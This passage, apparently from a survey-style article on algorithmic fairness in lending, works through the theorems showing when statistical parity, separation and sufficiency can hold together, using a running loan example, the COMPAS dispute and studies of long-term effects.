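| 1 | 20% | 25% |

We define the distance between two applicants as the difference in their scores divided by 3, so scores of 1 and 4 are a distance of 1 apart. The way to turn B's distribution into A's with the least total movement is to move 5% of B from score 1 to 2, 12% from 2 to 3, and 15% from 3 to 4. Each move covers a distance of one third, so the earthmover distance is (0.05 + 0.12 + 0.15) / 3 ≈ 0.107.

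No rule that treats similar applicants similarly can therefore have a parity gap above 10.7 points. Suppose members of B are matched with members of A under the plan that minimizes the average distance between them. The acceptance probabilities of each matched pair differ by at most the distance between them, so the average difference is at most the average distance, which is the earthmover distance. A rule that accepts people who score 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 reaches this limit, accepting 50% of A and 39.3% of B. The lender's actual gap is 12 points. It can exceed the limit because the lender's threshold refuses everyone who scores 2 and accepts everyone who scores 3, although the distance between them is only ⅓.

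Treating similar people similarly nearly guarantees parity when the groups are close together, but conflicts with it when they are far apart. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a protected group makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have poor credit, compared with 10% of everyone else. A lender that treats similar people similarly can advertise worse terms to people with poor credit. Requiring parity as well would force it to show nearly everyone the same mix of offers, regardless of credit.

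The same example also shows a danger of not requiring parity. A hostile lender could replace the worse offer with an insulting message. The message would drive away up to 90% of the protected group and only 10% of everyone else, even though the lender would still be treating people with similar credit alike.

Their compromise keeps parity and requires similar treatment only within each group. The method matches members of the protected group to members of the other group as close to them as possible, and treats them the same way as their matches. This protects against a lender that fills its quota with the worst risks.

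All of this depends on which distance is used. Friedler and colleagues argue that the right distance compares people's underlying qualities, which nobody can know without assuming that the measurements are accurate. Dwork and colleagues themselves mention a view of affirmative action on which the usual distance does not reflect potential that people lacked the resources to develop. Anyone who accepts that view should shrink the distances between the groups, and the theorem gives approximate parity if those distances are small enough.

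### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that neither statistical parity nor most other statistical criteria are necessary for fairness. In his thought experiment, everyone has a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and people are randomly assigned to two rooms. A predictor reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. It uses all the relevant information and ignores the rooms, so it does not seem unfair to anyone.

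Suppose room A has 12 coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance, and room B has 10 coins with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. The expected number of heads is 10 out of 20 in each room, so the base rates are equal. But the predictor predicts heads for 60% of the coins in room A and 50% in room B, which violates parity. If the coins land heads exactly as often as expected, its false positive rates are 30% in room A and 40% in room B, which violates separation. Hedden rejected every criterion he considered except calibration within groups.

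Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, find this kind of thought experiment a very persuasive argument that fairness does not require equal error rates in every possible situation. But they argue that a criterion can be a requirement in one context and not in another. They use a single definition of discrimination, under which a practice must normally make a socially significant group worse off, and describe one case where violating calibration between groups is discriminatory and another where it is not. Defenders of parity could make a similar argument.

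Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi replied to Hedden more directly in *People Are Not Coins* (2022). They argue that the two cases differ morally because the label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a lender predicts what one applicant will do from data about other people. A criterion that is unnecessary for coins may therefore still be necessary for people. This argument is a reason not to extend Hedden's conclusion from coins to lending, but it does not show that lending requires parity. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, a philosophical chapter, argues by contrast that not even calibration is necessary.

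Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks the debate about whether algorithms can be fair is misguided, because algorithms' statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. One can at least model that relationship for statistical parity.

### Effects over time

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what lending does to a group's credit scores. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, and people who are refused a loan keep the score they had. For a borrower who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

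Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ),

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the penalty for defaulting. As a bank accepts more of a group, starting with the best risks, the group's average score first rises by more and more. Beyond some point the extra loans do more harm than good, and eventually the average falls below where it started.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 75. Borrowers then gain on average if their chance of repaying is above 60%. A bank that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan might turn down anyone below 80%. Applicants between 60% and 80% would gain on average from loans the bank refuses them, and if parity leads the bank to accept them, their group's average score improves.

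The lender in the running example has already accepted most of the applicants in B who are likely to repay. Of its 380 borrowers there, 240 repay and 140 default, which raises the average score of B's 1,000 applicants by 1.5 points. To match A's acceptance rate, the lender makes 120 more loans to randomly chosen applicants without a clean payment record. Only about 12 of them repay, so B's average score falls by 6 points instead of rising by 1.5.

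Parity does less damage if the records are biased in the way described earlier. In that case, 280 of the first 380 borrowers and about 43 of the extra 120 repay, so B's average rises by about 3 points with parity, compared with 6.5 points without it. Liu and colleagues found more generally that when a bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, fairness criteria lower that group's average score in fewer circumstances. They also showed that parity can lower a group's average score in settings where equal opportunity does not, and that under a mild assumption a bank that only maximises profit never lowers it.

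Their model covers a single round of lending. They mention a study by Hu and Chen of a labour market in which requiring parity for temporary jobs leads to a fair long-run result in permanent ones. Later work on lending has been less encouraging. *FairSense* (2025) describes how a system that satisfies parity at first can become unfair if the group given extra loans defaults more often and its scores fall faster. In the simulations of *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), gaps in credit scores persisted even with fair models. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) illustrates the same failure of one-time fairness rules in a simple lending environment. It also finds that a policy pushed too far towards acceptance can produce large disparities.

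Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, looked for conditions under which a fairer policy is also better for the lender. Accepting an applicant on the borderline of being profitable costs the lender almost nothing, and if that applicant repays, their score rises and they are a better customer next time. So when the lender counts only the costs of loans it actually makes, and repayment raises scores, giving fairness little or no weight is a mistake, because another policy would be at least as good for the lender and at least as fair to the groups, and better on at least one of the two counts.

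This result holds if fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group. Parity can also come from refusing more people in the better-off group, and then the result holds only if the lender's gains in one group outweigh its losses in the other. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the other one. In tests on US credit scores, giving fairness a small weight was a mistake when the lender counted costs in this way. That supports moving towards parity, but not necessarily reaching it. Neither this study nor Liu and colleagues' study followed real borrowers after a lender adopted parity, and the changes in score are modelling assumptions.

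A lender can also gain while its borrowers end up worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues found that if a lender measures its success by the accuracy of its decisions, it can benefit when borrowers default, because their scores fall and it becomes easier to predict that they will default again.

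## Which other group fairness criteria can hold at the same time?

If two groups have the same base rate, one rule can satisfy statistical parity, separation and sufficiency together. Suppose 500 applicants in B would repay, as in A, and the lender still accepts 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. The two groups then have identical confusion tables, so all their rates are equal.

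When base rates differ, as they do in the example (50% and 30%), parity and sufficiency cannot both hold. Parity and separation can both hold only if the decisions are independent of the outcome, and separation and sufficiency only if prediction is perfect. Weaker versions of the criteria, such as equal opportunity, are much easier to combine.

In the proofs below, p is a group's base rate, q its acceptance rate, t its true positive rate, f its false positive rate and v its positive predictive value.

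### Parity and separation

The acceptance rate is a mixture of the two error-related rates, which we can rearrange:

q = tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

Under separation, t and f are the same in both groups. Subtracting B's acceptance rate from A's therefore leaves

q_A − q_B = (t − f)(p_A − p_B).

The lender's parity gap is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or 12 points. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or t = f. If t = f, people who would repay and people who would default are equally likely to get a loan, so the decision carries no information about repayment.

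The same argument works for scores. Let r₁ be the share of people with a positive outcome who receive some score s, and r₀ the share of people with a negative outcome who receive it. Under separation these shares are the same in every group, so a fraction r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)p of a group with base rate p receives the score s. If the base rates differ, these fractions are equal only if r₁ = r₀. Parity requires equal fractions for every s, so the score must be independent of the outcome. Barocas and colleagues prove the result in this form and point out that any useful score is related to the outcome.

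Bargh and colleagues show the conflict as a picture. They plot the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. For a group with base rate p, all the combinations that produce an acceptance rate of q lie on the line

t = q/p − ((1 − p)/p) f.

The slope depends only on the base rate, and is −1 for group A and −7/3 for group B. Suppose the lender wants to accept 44% of each group. Because the slopes differ, the two groups' lines cross exactly once, at the point where both rates are 44%. In general, the lines for an acceptance rate of q cross at (q, q), because a rule that accepts a share q of the people with each outcome accepts a share q of everyone, whatever the base rate. All these crossing points lie on the diagonal t = f, where a rule does no better than chance. The lender's own point, with f = 0.2 and t = 0.8, is well above the diagonal.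 At that point, the lender accepts 50% of group A and 38% of group B.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate the possible compromises with a hypothetical bank that selects mortgage applications for a closer look. One-third of the 6,000 experienced applicants and one-tenth of the 2,000 young applicants would repay on time. In each cell of the table, the figure for experienced workers comes first.

| What the bank equalises | False positive rates | True positive rates | Acceptance rates |
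|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, by ignoring the outcome | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Both error rates | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 43%, 34% |
| Acceptance and true positive rates | 10%, 26% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| Acceptance and false positive rates | 30%, 30% | 45%, 80% | 35%, 35% |

When base rates differ, a selection rule can satisfy both parity and separation only if its selections are unrelated to the outcome. Random selection would satisfy both, but so would a bank's rule of accepting every application with an odd reference number, if the numbers had nothing to do with group or repayment.

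It is sensible to check for unequal base rates before relying on a parity test, because neither parity nor a parity gap shows whether error rates are equal across groups. This check is hard to do because auditors most often use parity where nobody has recorded the outcomes. They would then need an estimate of the base rates from another source.

Error rates can differ widely between groups under parity. Barocas and colleagues used real credit scores from 2003 Federal Reserve data on about 174,000 people in four racial groups. They set a threshold for each group to maximize profit while accepting the same share of every group, assuming that a default costs six times as much as a repaid loan earns. With these thresholds, the share of defaulters who got a loan was more than three times as high among Black people as among Asian people.

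### Outcomes with more than two values

The proof that parity excludes separation applies only when there are two possible outcomes, as Barocas and colleagues note. It therefore does not cover a lender that distinguishes between customers who default, repay late and repay on time.

| Outcome | Chance of acceptance, either group | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
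| Repays late | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Repays on time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Separation holds because the chance of acceptance depends only on the outcome. The acceptance rates are

- A: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.50
- B: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50

so parity holds as well. Yet the groups have different outcomes, and the decisions are informative, since people who repay on time are four times as likely to get a loan as people who default.

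B has larger shares of both the best and the worst customers, and the two differences cancel out. This cannot happen with only two outcomes, because a larger share of people who repay means a smaller share who default, and both differences push B's acceptance rate in the same direction.

The example works because neither group has clearly better outcomes. Suppose instead that 20% of A default, 40% repay late and 40% repay on time, while in B the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. With the same chance of acceptance for each outcome, the lender accepts 56% of A and 44% of B. More generally, if A has a larger share of people who repay on time and a larger share who repay at all, any rule that satisfies separation and is more likely to accept people with better outcomes must accept a larger share of A. Having three outcomes therefore does little to make parity and separation compatible when one group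 does worse on both measures, which is the situation that most worries supporters of parity.

Whether separation holds also depends on how the lender records outcomes. If it counts late repayment as failure, only two outcomes remain and the conflict returns. With the same lending decisions, the true positive rate is still 80% in both groups, but the false positive rate is now 42.5% in A and 30% in B.

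### Parity and one half of separation

Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so a rule can satisfy both it and statistical parity. Suppose the lender accepts 50% of each group and 80% of the people in each group who would repay. The decisions in A don't change, and the false positive rate there stays at 20%. In B, 240 of the 500 loans go to people who would repay. The other 260 must go to people who would default. There are 700 of them, so the false positive rate in B is 37%.

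B gets 120 more loans than under the original rule, all to people who would default, because the lender was already accepting 80% of the people in B who would repay and equal opportunity stops it from accepting more of them. The positive predictive value in B drops from 63% to 48%.

For any t and q shared by both groups, the false positive rates differ by

f_B − f_A = (t − q)(p_A − p_B) / ((1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)).

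With t = 0.8 and q = 0.5, this gives a difference of 0.06/0.35, or about 17 percentage points. If the lender accepts only 40% of each group but keeps the true positive rate at 80%, the difference grows to about 23 points. It disappears only when q = t, which means the lender accepts 80% of applicants regardless of whether they would repay.

The lender could equalise false positive rates instead. If it keeps them at 20% and accepts 38% of each group, B is unaffected, but the true positive rate in A falls from 80% to 56%. The 120 people in A who no longer get loans would all have repaid. The lender also cannot raise B's acceptance rate to A's old rate of 50% while keeping false positive rates at 20%, because it would need to lend to 360 people in B who would repay, and there are only 300.

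So when base rates differ, a lender that wants parity can choose which group the extra errors affect. If it equalizes true positive rates, it gives more people in B loans they cannot repay, and if it equalizes false positive rates, it turns away more people in A who could repay.

### Parity and sufficiency

A group's base rate is also a mixture of its predictive values. The people who would repay are either among the accepted or among the rejected, so

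p = q × v + (1 − q) × (1 − n),

where n is the negative predictive value. For A this is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.50. For B it is 0.38 × 0.632 + 0.62 × 0.097 = 0.30.

Under parity both groups have the same q, and under sufficiency they have the same v and n. The right-hand side is then the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If the base rates differ, no rule can satisfy both criteria.

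Barocas and colleagues give a more general proof, which uses a rule of probability called contraction. If a score S is independent of the group G, and the outcome Y is independent of G among people with the same score, then the pair (Y, S) is independent of G:

S ⊥ G and Y ⊥ G | S ⟹ (Y, S) ⊥ G ⟹ Y ⊥ G.

If the same share of each group has each score, and each score goes with the same mix of outcomes in both groups, then both groups have the same mix of outcomes overall. The proof works for any number of scores and outcomes, so the cancellation in the three-outcome example cannot make these two criteria hold together when the groups' outcomes differ.

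Ignoring the outcome doesn't equalize the predictive values either. If the lender accepts 44% of each group at random, half of those accepted in A would repay but only 30% of those accepted in B, so the positive predictive values differ by as much as the base rates. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that parity could be combined with equal predictive values if the model were completely useless, but a useless model can only reconcile parity with separation, not with sufficiency.

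Kleinberg and colleagues show that when base rates differ, scores calibrated by group cannot satisfy even a weak version of parity that requires only equal average scores. They use the fact that the average of a calibrated score in a group equals the group's base rate, because 70% of the people who score 0.7 have a positive outcome, and likewise for every other score. Calibrated scores must therefore average 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B.

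Equal positive predictive values alone are compatible with parity. The people who are accepted and would repay make up a share qv of the group, and also a share tp, so

qv = tp.

If q and v are equal across groups, tp must be equal, so the ratio of the true positive rates is the inverse of the ratio of the base rates, according to *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020). Suppose that in each group the lender accepts 300 people and 240 of them repay. The positive predictive value is 80% in both groups, but the true positive rate is 48% in A and 80% in B. Even if the lender accepted everyone in B who would repay, it could accept at most 60% of those in A who would. The review concludes that such a rule is of limited use when base rates are far apart.

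A rule can satisfy any two of parity, equal opportunity and equal positive predictive values. The equation qv = tp implies that it cannot satisfy all three when base rates differ, unless it accepts nobody who would have a positive outcome.

### Separation, sufficiency and the COMPAS dispute

The conflict between separation and sufficiency became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica analysed its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk, and among those who did reoffend, they were about half as likely to have been rated low-risk.

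Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that about the same share of black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. A separate response by Flores and colleagues found that the scores were calibrated. ProPublica objected to a violation of separation, while the replies relied on versions of sufficiency.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right about the numbers. The paper links the rates by an identity, which follows from qv = tp and the formula for the acceptance rate:

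f = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − v) / v) × t.

If two groups have the same positive predictive value v but different base rates, they cannot have both the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f. The lender's t and f are equal across groups, so v has to differ. In group B, f = (0.3/0.7) × (0.368/0.632) × 0.8 = 0.2.

In the 6,150 records Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. A "positive" here is a high-risk rating, so a false positive harms the defendant. If positive predictive values and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because the true positive rate was also higher for black defendants.

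ProPublica had counted scores above 4 out of 10 as high-risk, and critics thought 7 was a more suitable cut-off. Chouldechova found large differences in error rates at 7 too. Positive predictive values were roughly equal at every cut-off from 4 upwards, so error rates had to differ at each one.

Chouldechova also considered the case where a high-risk rating brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk rating the minimum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the races' average penalties then differ by the difference in false positive rates times the gap between the maximum and the minimum. If the maximum were ten months longer than the minimum, false positive rates of 40% and 20% would give these defendants an average of four months above the minimum in one group and two in the other.

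None of this settles whether COMPAS was fair. The result also concerns recorded reoffending, which usually means a new arrest. If arrest records are biased against black people, the true base rates may be closer than 51% and 39%.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions. The score is calibrated by group, people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups, and so do people with a negative outcome. The last two conditions are weaker than separation because they compare only averages. Let y be the average score of people with a positive outcome and x the average score of people with a negative outcome. A calibrated score averages p, so in each group

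py + (1 − p)x = p.

In the loan example, the two equations are 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5 for A and 0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3 for B. Their only solution is y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone who would repay gets a score of 1 and everyone who would default gets 0, which is perfect prediction. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. This is true whether a computer program or a person assigns the scores.

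Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, also draw this result as lines. Their plot has the average score of people with a negative outcome on the horizontal axis and the average shortfall of the score from 1 among people with a positive outcome on the vertical axis. A group's possible calibrated scores lie on a line through the origin with slope (1 − p)/p, where p is the group's base rate. Lines for different base rates meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect, whereas the lines in the picture for parity and separation meet only where prediction is worthless.

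Even perfect predictions violate parity when base rates differ, which is why Hardt and colleagues object to the criterion. If separation holds, the parity gap approaches the full difference in base rates as the lender's predictions improve.

### Exactly when separation and sufficiency can both hold

For decisions, separation and sufficiency are incompatible if base rates differ between groups and at least one of the decisions is sometimes given to people with each possible outcome. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves a version of this for any number of outcomes and groups. For two outcomes, we can see this from the odds, the number of people who would repay for each person who would default.

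1. Among accepted people, the odds are the group's overall odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/f.
2. Separation makes t/f the same in both groups.
3. Sufficiency makes the odds among accepted people the same in both groups.
4. The overall odds must then be the same, and so must the base rates.

For the lender, t/f is 4. The overall odds are 1 in A and 3/7 in B, so the odds among borrowers are 4 in A and 12/7 in B. These correspond to the positive predictive values of 80% and 63%.

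The argument needs t and f to be above zero, which means the lender accepts some people who would repay and some who would default. If either is zero, the same argument applies to rejections, provided the lender rejects some people of each kind. Both versions fail only for a rule that accepts everybody who would repay and nobody who would default, or for one that does the opposite. Barocas and colleagues state that the two criteria cannot both hold if a rule makes any false positive decisions. A rule that is always wrong is an exception, but it has no practical importance.

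Equal positive predictive values are easier to combine with separation than full sufficiency is. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that Chouldechova's conflict also disappears if a rule makes no false positive decisions. Suppose a lender accepts 40% of the people in each group who would repay and none of those who would default. Separation holds, and the positive predictive value is 100% in both groups. But sufficiency fails, because 37.5% of the people rejected in A would have repaid, compared with 20% in B.

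Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) show in *Fairness Metrics* that equal positive predictive values are also compatible with equal opportunity. If the lender could reduce the number of defaulters it accepts in B from 140 to 60, both groups would have a true positive rate of 80% and a positive predictive value of 80%. The false positive rate would be 20% in A but 9% in B. The lender would then accept 500 people from A and 300 from B, so the parity gap would grow from 12 to 20 percentage points. Acceptance rates are always proportional to base rates when the groups have equal true positive rates and equal positive predictive values.

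Pleiss and colleagues found that a calibrated score can likewise satisfy one error condition but not two. They satisfy the one condition by withholding information. Suppose people who would repay have an average score of 0.70 in group A and 0.77 in group B. The lender can pick a seventh of B's applicants at random and replace their scores with B's base rate, 0.3. The average for people in B who would repay drops to 0.70, and the scores remain calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues call this unsatisfactory because it makes predictions worse for randomly chosen people and better for nobody.

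The conflict can be weaker when outcomes are numerical, such as the amount a borrower repays, and the criteria compare only averages. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that differences in one part of the outcome range can then cancel out differences in another, much as in the three-outcome example. It proves that the conflict returns under extra conditions, one of which is that a group's share of the people with a given outcome only rises, or only falls, as the outcome increases. The three-outcome example does not meet this condition. If the groups are equally large, B makes up two-thirds of the defaulters, a quarter of the late payers and two-thirds of those who repay on time.

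### Different criteria for the score and the decision

All of these results apply two criteria to the same thing, either a score or a decision. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, instead require the score to be calibrated by group and the decisions based on it to satisfy separation. Both can hold when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, even if the decision-maker uses one threshold for everyone.

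For example, the lender's existing decisions already satisfy separation, so the lender only needs a calibrated score that reproduces them with a shared threshold. In group A, 80% of accepted and 20% of rejected applicants would repay, so the lender gives them scores of 0.80 and 0.20. In group B, the scores are 0.63 and 0.10. The scores are calibrated because each equals the repayment rate of the applicants who receive it, and a threshold of 0.5 in both groups reproduces every decision.

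Reich and Vijaykumar prove that this works exactly when, in each group, the positive predictive value is at least the threshold and the share of rejected people who have a positive outcome is below it. For the lender's decisions, any threshold above 0.20 and up to 0.63 works. A lender that required at least an 80% chance of repayment could not use these decisions, because only 63% of borrowers in B repay. More informative data make the condition easier to meet.

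Applying their method to COMPAS eliminated the differences in error rates and kept the scores calibrated, so calibration alone had not made those differences inevitable. However, a high-risk rating would no longer have the same positive predictive value for both races, so Northpointe's defence would fail.

A calibrated score can satisfy statistical parity at one threshold even when the groups' base rates differ. Suppose half of group A scores 0.8 and the other half 0.2, while half of group B scores 0.6 and the other half 0. These scores can be calibrated if the base rates equal the average scores, 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B. A threshold of 0.5 accepts half of each group, but a threshold of 0.7 accepts half of A and nobody in B. Parity at every threshold would make the score independent of the group, which is incompatible with sufficiency when base rates differ.

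### Who proved what

Versions of these conflicts were known long before COMPAS. According to Barocas and colleagues, Darlington's 1971 paper gave a visual argument that its four criteria, which include relaxed forms of separation and sufficiency, are incompatible except in degenerate cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues posted their theorem in September 2016, and Chouldechova posted a first version of the COMPAS paper that October. The two results were independent, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues reached a similar conclusion to Chouldechova's at about the same time. None of these results is about parity. Chouldechova defines parity but sets it aside as hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Mitchell and colleagues credit Barocas and colleagues with the proofs that parity conflicts with separation and sufficiency.

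Later papers often attribute all of this to Kleinberg and colleagues. In *The Impossibility Theorem of Machine Fairness*, for instance, Saravanakumar (2020) credits them with a theorem that at most one of parity, separation and equal predictive values can hold. Saravanakumar also swaps the formulas for the last two. Kleinberg and colleagues do say, in a short remark after their proof, that parity conflicts with calibration and with their two conditions on average scores. They overlook one exception. If everyone gets the same score, the groups have equal average scores, both overall and among people with each outcome, even when base rates differ.

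The table lists the results for two groups with different base rates and, unless it states otherwise, two outcomes.

| Criteria | Can both hold? | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Parity and separation | Only if decisions are unrelated to the outcome | Equal error rates leave a gap of 12 points |
| Parity and separation, three or more outcomes | Yes, if differences between the groups cancel out | Not applicable |
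| Parity and equal opportunity | Yes, but false positive rates differ unless decisions are unrelated to the outcome | 20% in A and 37% in B, at 50% acceptance |
| Parity and sufficiency | Never, with any number of outcomes | No rule exists |
| Parity and equal positive predictive values | Yes, with true positive rates in inverse proportion to base rates | 48% in A and 80% in B, at 30% acceptance |
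| Separation and sufficiency | Only if decisions are always right or always wrong | Perfect prediction leaves a parity gap of 20 points |
| Separation and equal positive predictive values | Only if there are no false positives or no true positives | Possible for a lender whose borrowers all repay |
| Equal opportunity and equal positive predictive values | Yes, with acceptance rates proportional to base rates | 50% in A and 30% in B |
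| Calibrated score, with separation for decisions | Yes, if predictive values are high enough for the threshold | Any threshold above 0.20 and up to 0.63 |

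## How much conflict remains when the criteria need only hold approximately?

Auditors rarely demand exact equality. If acceptance rates and error rates may each differ between groups by a few points, a lender can often satisfy both statistical parity and separation even when base rates differ. The tolerance needed grows with the difference in base rates and with how well the lender predicts repayment. Parity and sufficiency are harder to reconcile, because their two tolerances must add up to at least the difference in base rates.

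### Parity and separation

Let ε be the parity gap, and let η be the larger of the two differences between groups in true and false positive rates. The formula for the acceptance rate gives

q_A − q_B = p_A(t_A − t_B) + (1 − p_A)(f_A − f_B) + (p_A − p_B)(t_B − f_B).

The first two terms on the right are a weighted average of the differences in error rates, so together they are at most η in size. The left-hand side is ε in size. The last term can therefore be no larger than the two combined:

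ε + η ≥ |t_B − f_B| × |p_A − p_B|.

Swapping the groups gives the same bound with t_A − f_A. The difference t − f measures predictive power and is 0 for a rule that ignores the outcome and 1 for a perfect rule. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a general version of the bound that also covers scores and the features a model learns from.

For the lender, the sum must be at least 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. At present the parity gap accounts for all 0.12, and the error rates are equal. Suppose the lender instead refuses a random 6% of the applicants in A with a clean payment record and accepts a random 6% of those in B without one.

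| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 75.2% | 81.2% | 6 points |
| False positive rate | 18.8% | 24.8% | 6 points |
| Acceptance rate | 47.0% | 41.7% | 5.3 points |

The lender now meets a tolerance of 6 points on all three rates but makes 48 more wrong decisions among 2,000 applicants. The sum is 11.3 points rather than 12 because the random decisions lowered t − f to 0.564 in both groups. With better data, the lender could keep t − f at 0.6. If it accepted 74% of the people in A who would repay and 14% of those who would default, and left its decisions in B unchanged, the acceptance rates would be 44% in A and 38% in B, and all three differences would be exactly 6 points.

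The next table gives the smallest possible value of ε + η, in percentage points.

| Difference in base rates | t − f = 0.3 | t − f = 0.6 | t − f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 points | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 20 points | 6 | 12 | 18 |

With a tolerance of 5 points for each criterion, the two conflict only in the cells above 10. Better prediction makes this conflict worse, but it reduces the conflict between separation and sufficiency. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximate versions of their conditions can hold together only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

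Reoffending is hard to predict, so the criteria conflict little on the COMPAS data. Recorded reoffending differs by 12 points between black and white defendants, and a rule that is right about two-thirds of the time has a t − f of roughly 0.34, so the gaps need only add up to about 4 points. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, used these data to test an existing method that constrains only acceptance rates. It cut the parity gap from 28 points to 6 and the differences in true and false positive rates to 4 and 3 points, while accuracy fell from 68% to 67%.

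The bound is only a minimum, and a model trained for parity can do much worse. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) compared such a model with an unconstrained one. On the Adult data, training for parity reduced the parity gap between men and women from 0.17 to 0.004 but raised the equal-opportunity gap from 0.08 to 0.32. The shift was smaller on data from the American Community Survey (ACS), where the parity gap fell from 0.09 to 0.03 and the equal-opportunity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.06.

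Matsui Smola and Smola similarly found that, on Adult, COMPAS and ACS data, most methods that try to remove group information from a model's features kept far less predictive power than the bound allows for the gaps they left. Choosing a separate, partly random threshold for each group reached the bound, up to the most predictive rule that satisfies separation exactly. Gaining more predictive power than that rule required unequal error rates and improved predictions only for the group that was easier to predict.

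### Parity and sufficiency

A similar calculation works for predictive values. Let σ be the larger of the differences between groups in positive and negative predictive value. Since a group's base rate is a mixture of its predictive values, with the acceptance rate as the weight,

p_A − p_B = q_A(v_A − v_B) + (1 − q_A)(n_B − n_A) + (q_A − q_B)(v_B + n_B − 1).

The first two terms are together at most σ in size. The last is at most ε, because v + n − 1 lies between −1 and 1. Hence

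ε + σ ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

For the lender, the sum must be at least 20 points, whatever the quality of its predictions. If the lender keeps the parity gap to 5 points, at least one of the predictive values must differ between the groups by 15 points or more, and the lender can choose which. An auditor who checks only whether accepted applicants repay equally often in both groups may therefore miss a large difference among the applicants the lender turned away.

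### Counting the combinations that pass

Attempts to measure how far a tolerance eases the conflict began in 2022. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argued that practitioners usually accept approximate equality, and that the impossibility theorems matter less in practice than people think. They tested false positive rates, false negative rates and either accuracy or positive predictive values, but not statistical parity.

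For the version with accuracy they derived a formula. If all three rates may differ by up to γ and the base rates differ by Δ, the share of all possible pairs of error rates in one group that the other group can match is

4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ².

With a margin of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, this is 75%. The figure for parity and separation is also 75%, apart from edge effects, but Bell and colleagues' optimism does not extend to parity because different pairs pass. With accuracy, a pair passes if the false positive and false negative rates are within 50 points of each other, which includes perfect prediction. With parity, a pair passes if t − f is at most 0.5 in size, so the passing pairs are centred on rules that do no better than chance. The lender, whose two error rates are both 20%, passes with accuracy but fails with parity.

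When they used positive predictive values instead of accuracy, they found no simple formula, so they had a computer list the combinations, with every rate rounded to a whole percentage point. Across all pairs of base rates, the number of combinations rose from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a margin of 10 points. With a margin of 5 points, there were many combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and the number was highest when both were near 50%. Higher positive predictive values also allowed more combinations.

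They then looked for actual selections in five datasets: Ukrainian school examinations, Portuguese pupils' results, Taiwanese loans, diabetes risk in Bangladesh and US census data. For each dataset and protected attribute, they asked whether one could select some number of people so that all three criteria held within a small margin, without lowering the positive predictive value, which they capped at 70%. This was impossible for only 3 of 32 combinations of prediction task and attribute. In the Taiwanese data, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, it was possible at any selection size. In the diabetes data, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, it was possible only when selecting between 5% and 10% of people.

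The search picked people whose outcomes were already known. A lender has to choose before anyone repays, and its data may not distinguish the people it would need to accept from those it would need to refuse. Jiang and Dobriban make this criticism, and Bell and colleagues themselves leave open how to find a model that makes such selections.

### Limiting several gaps at once

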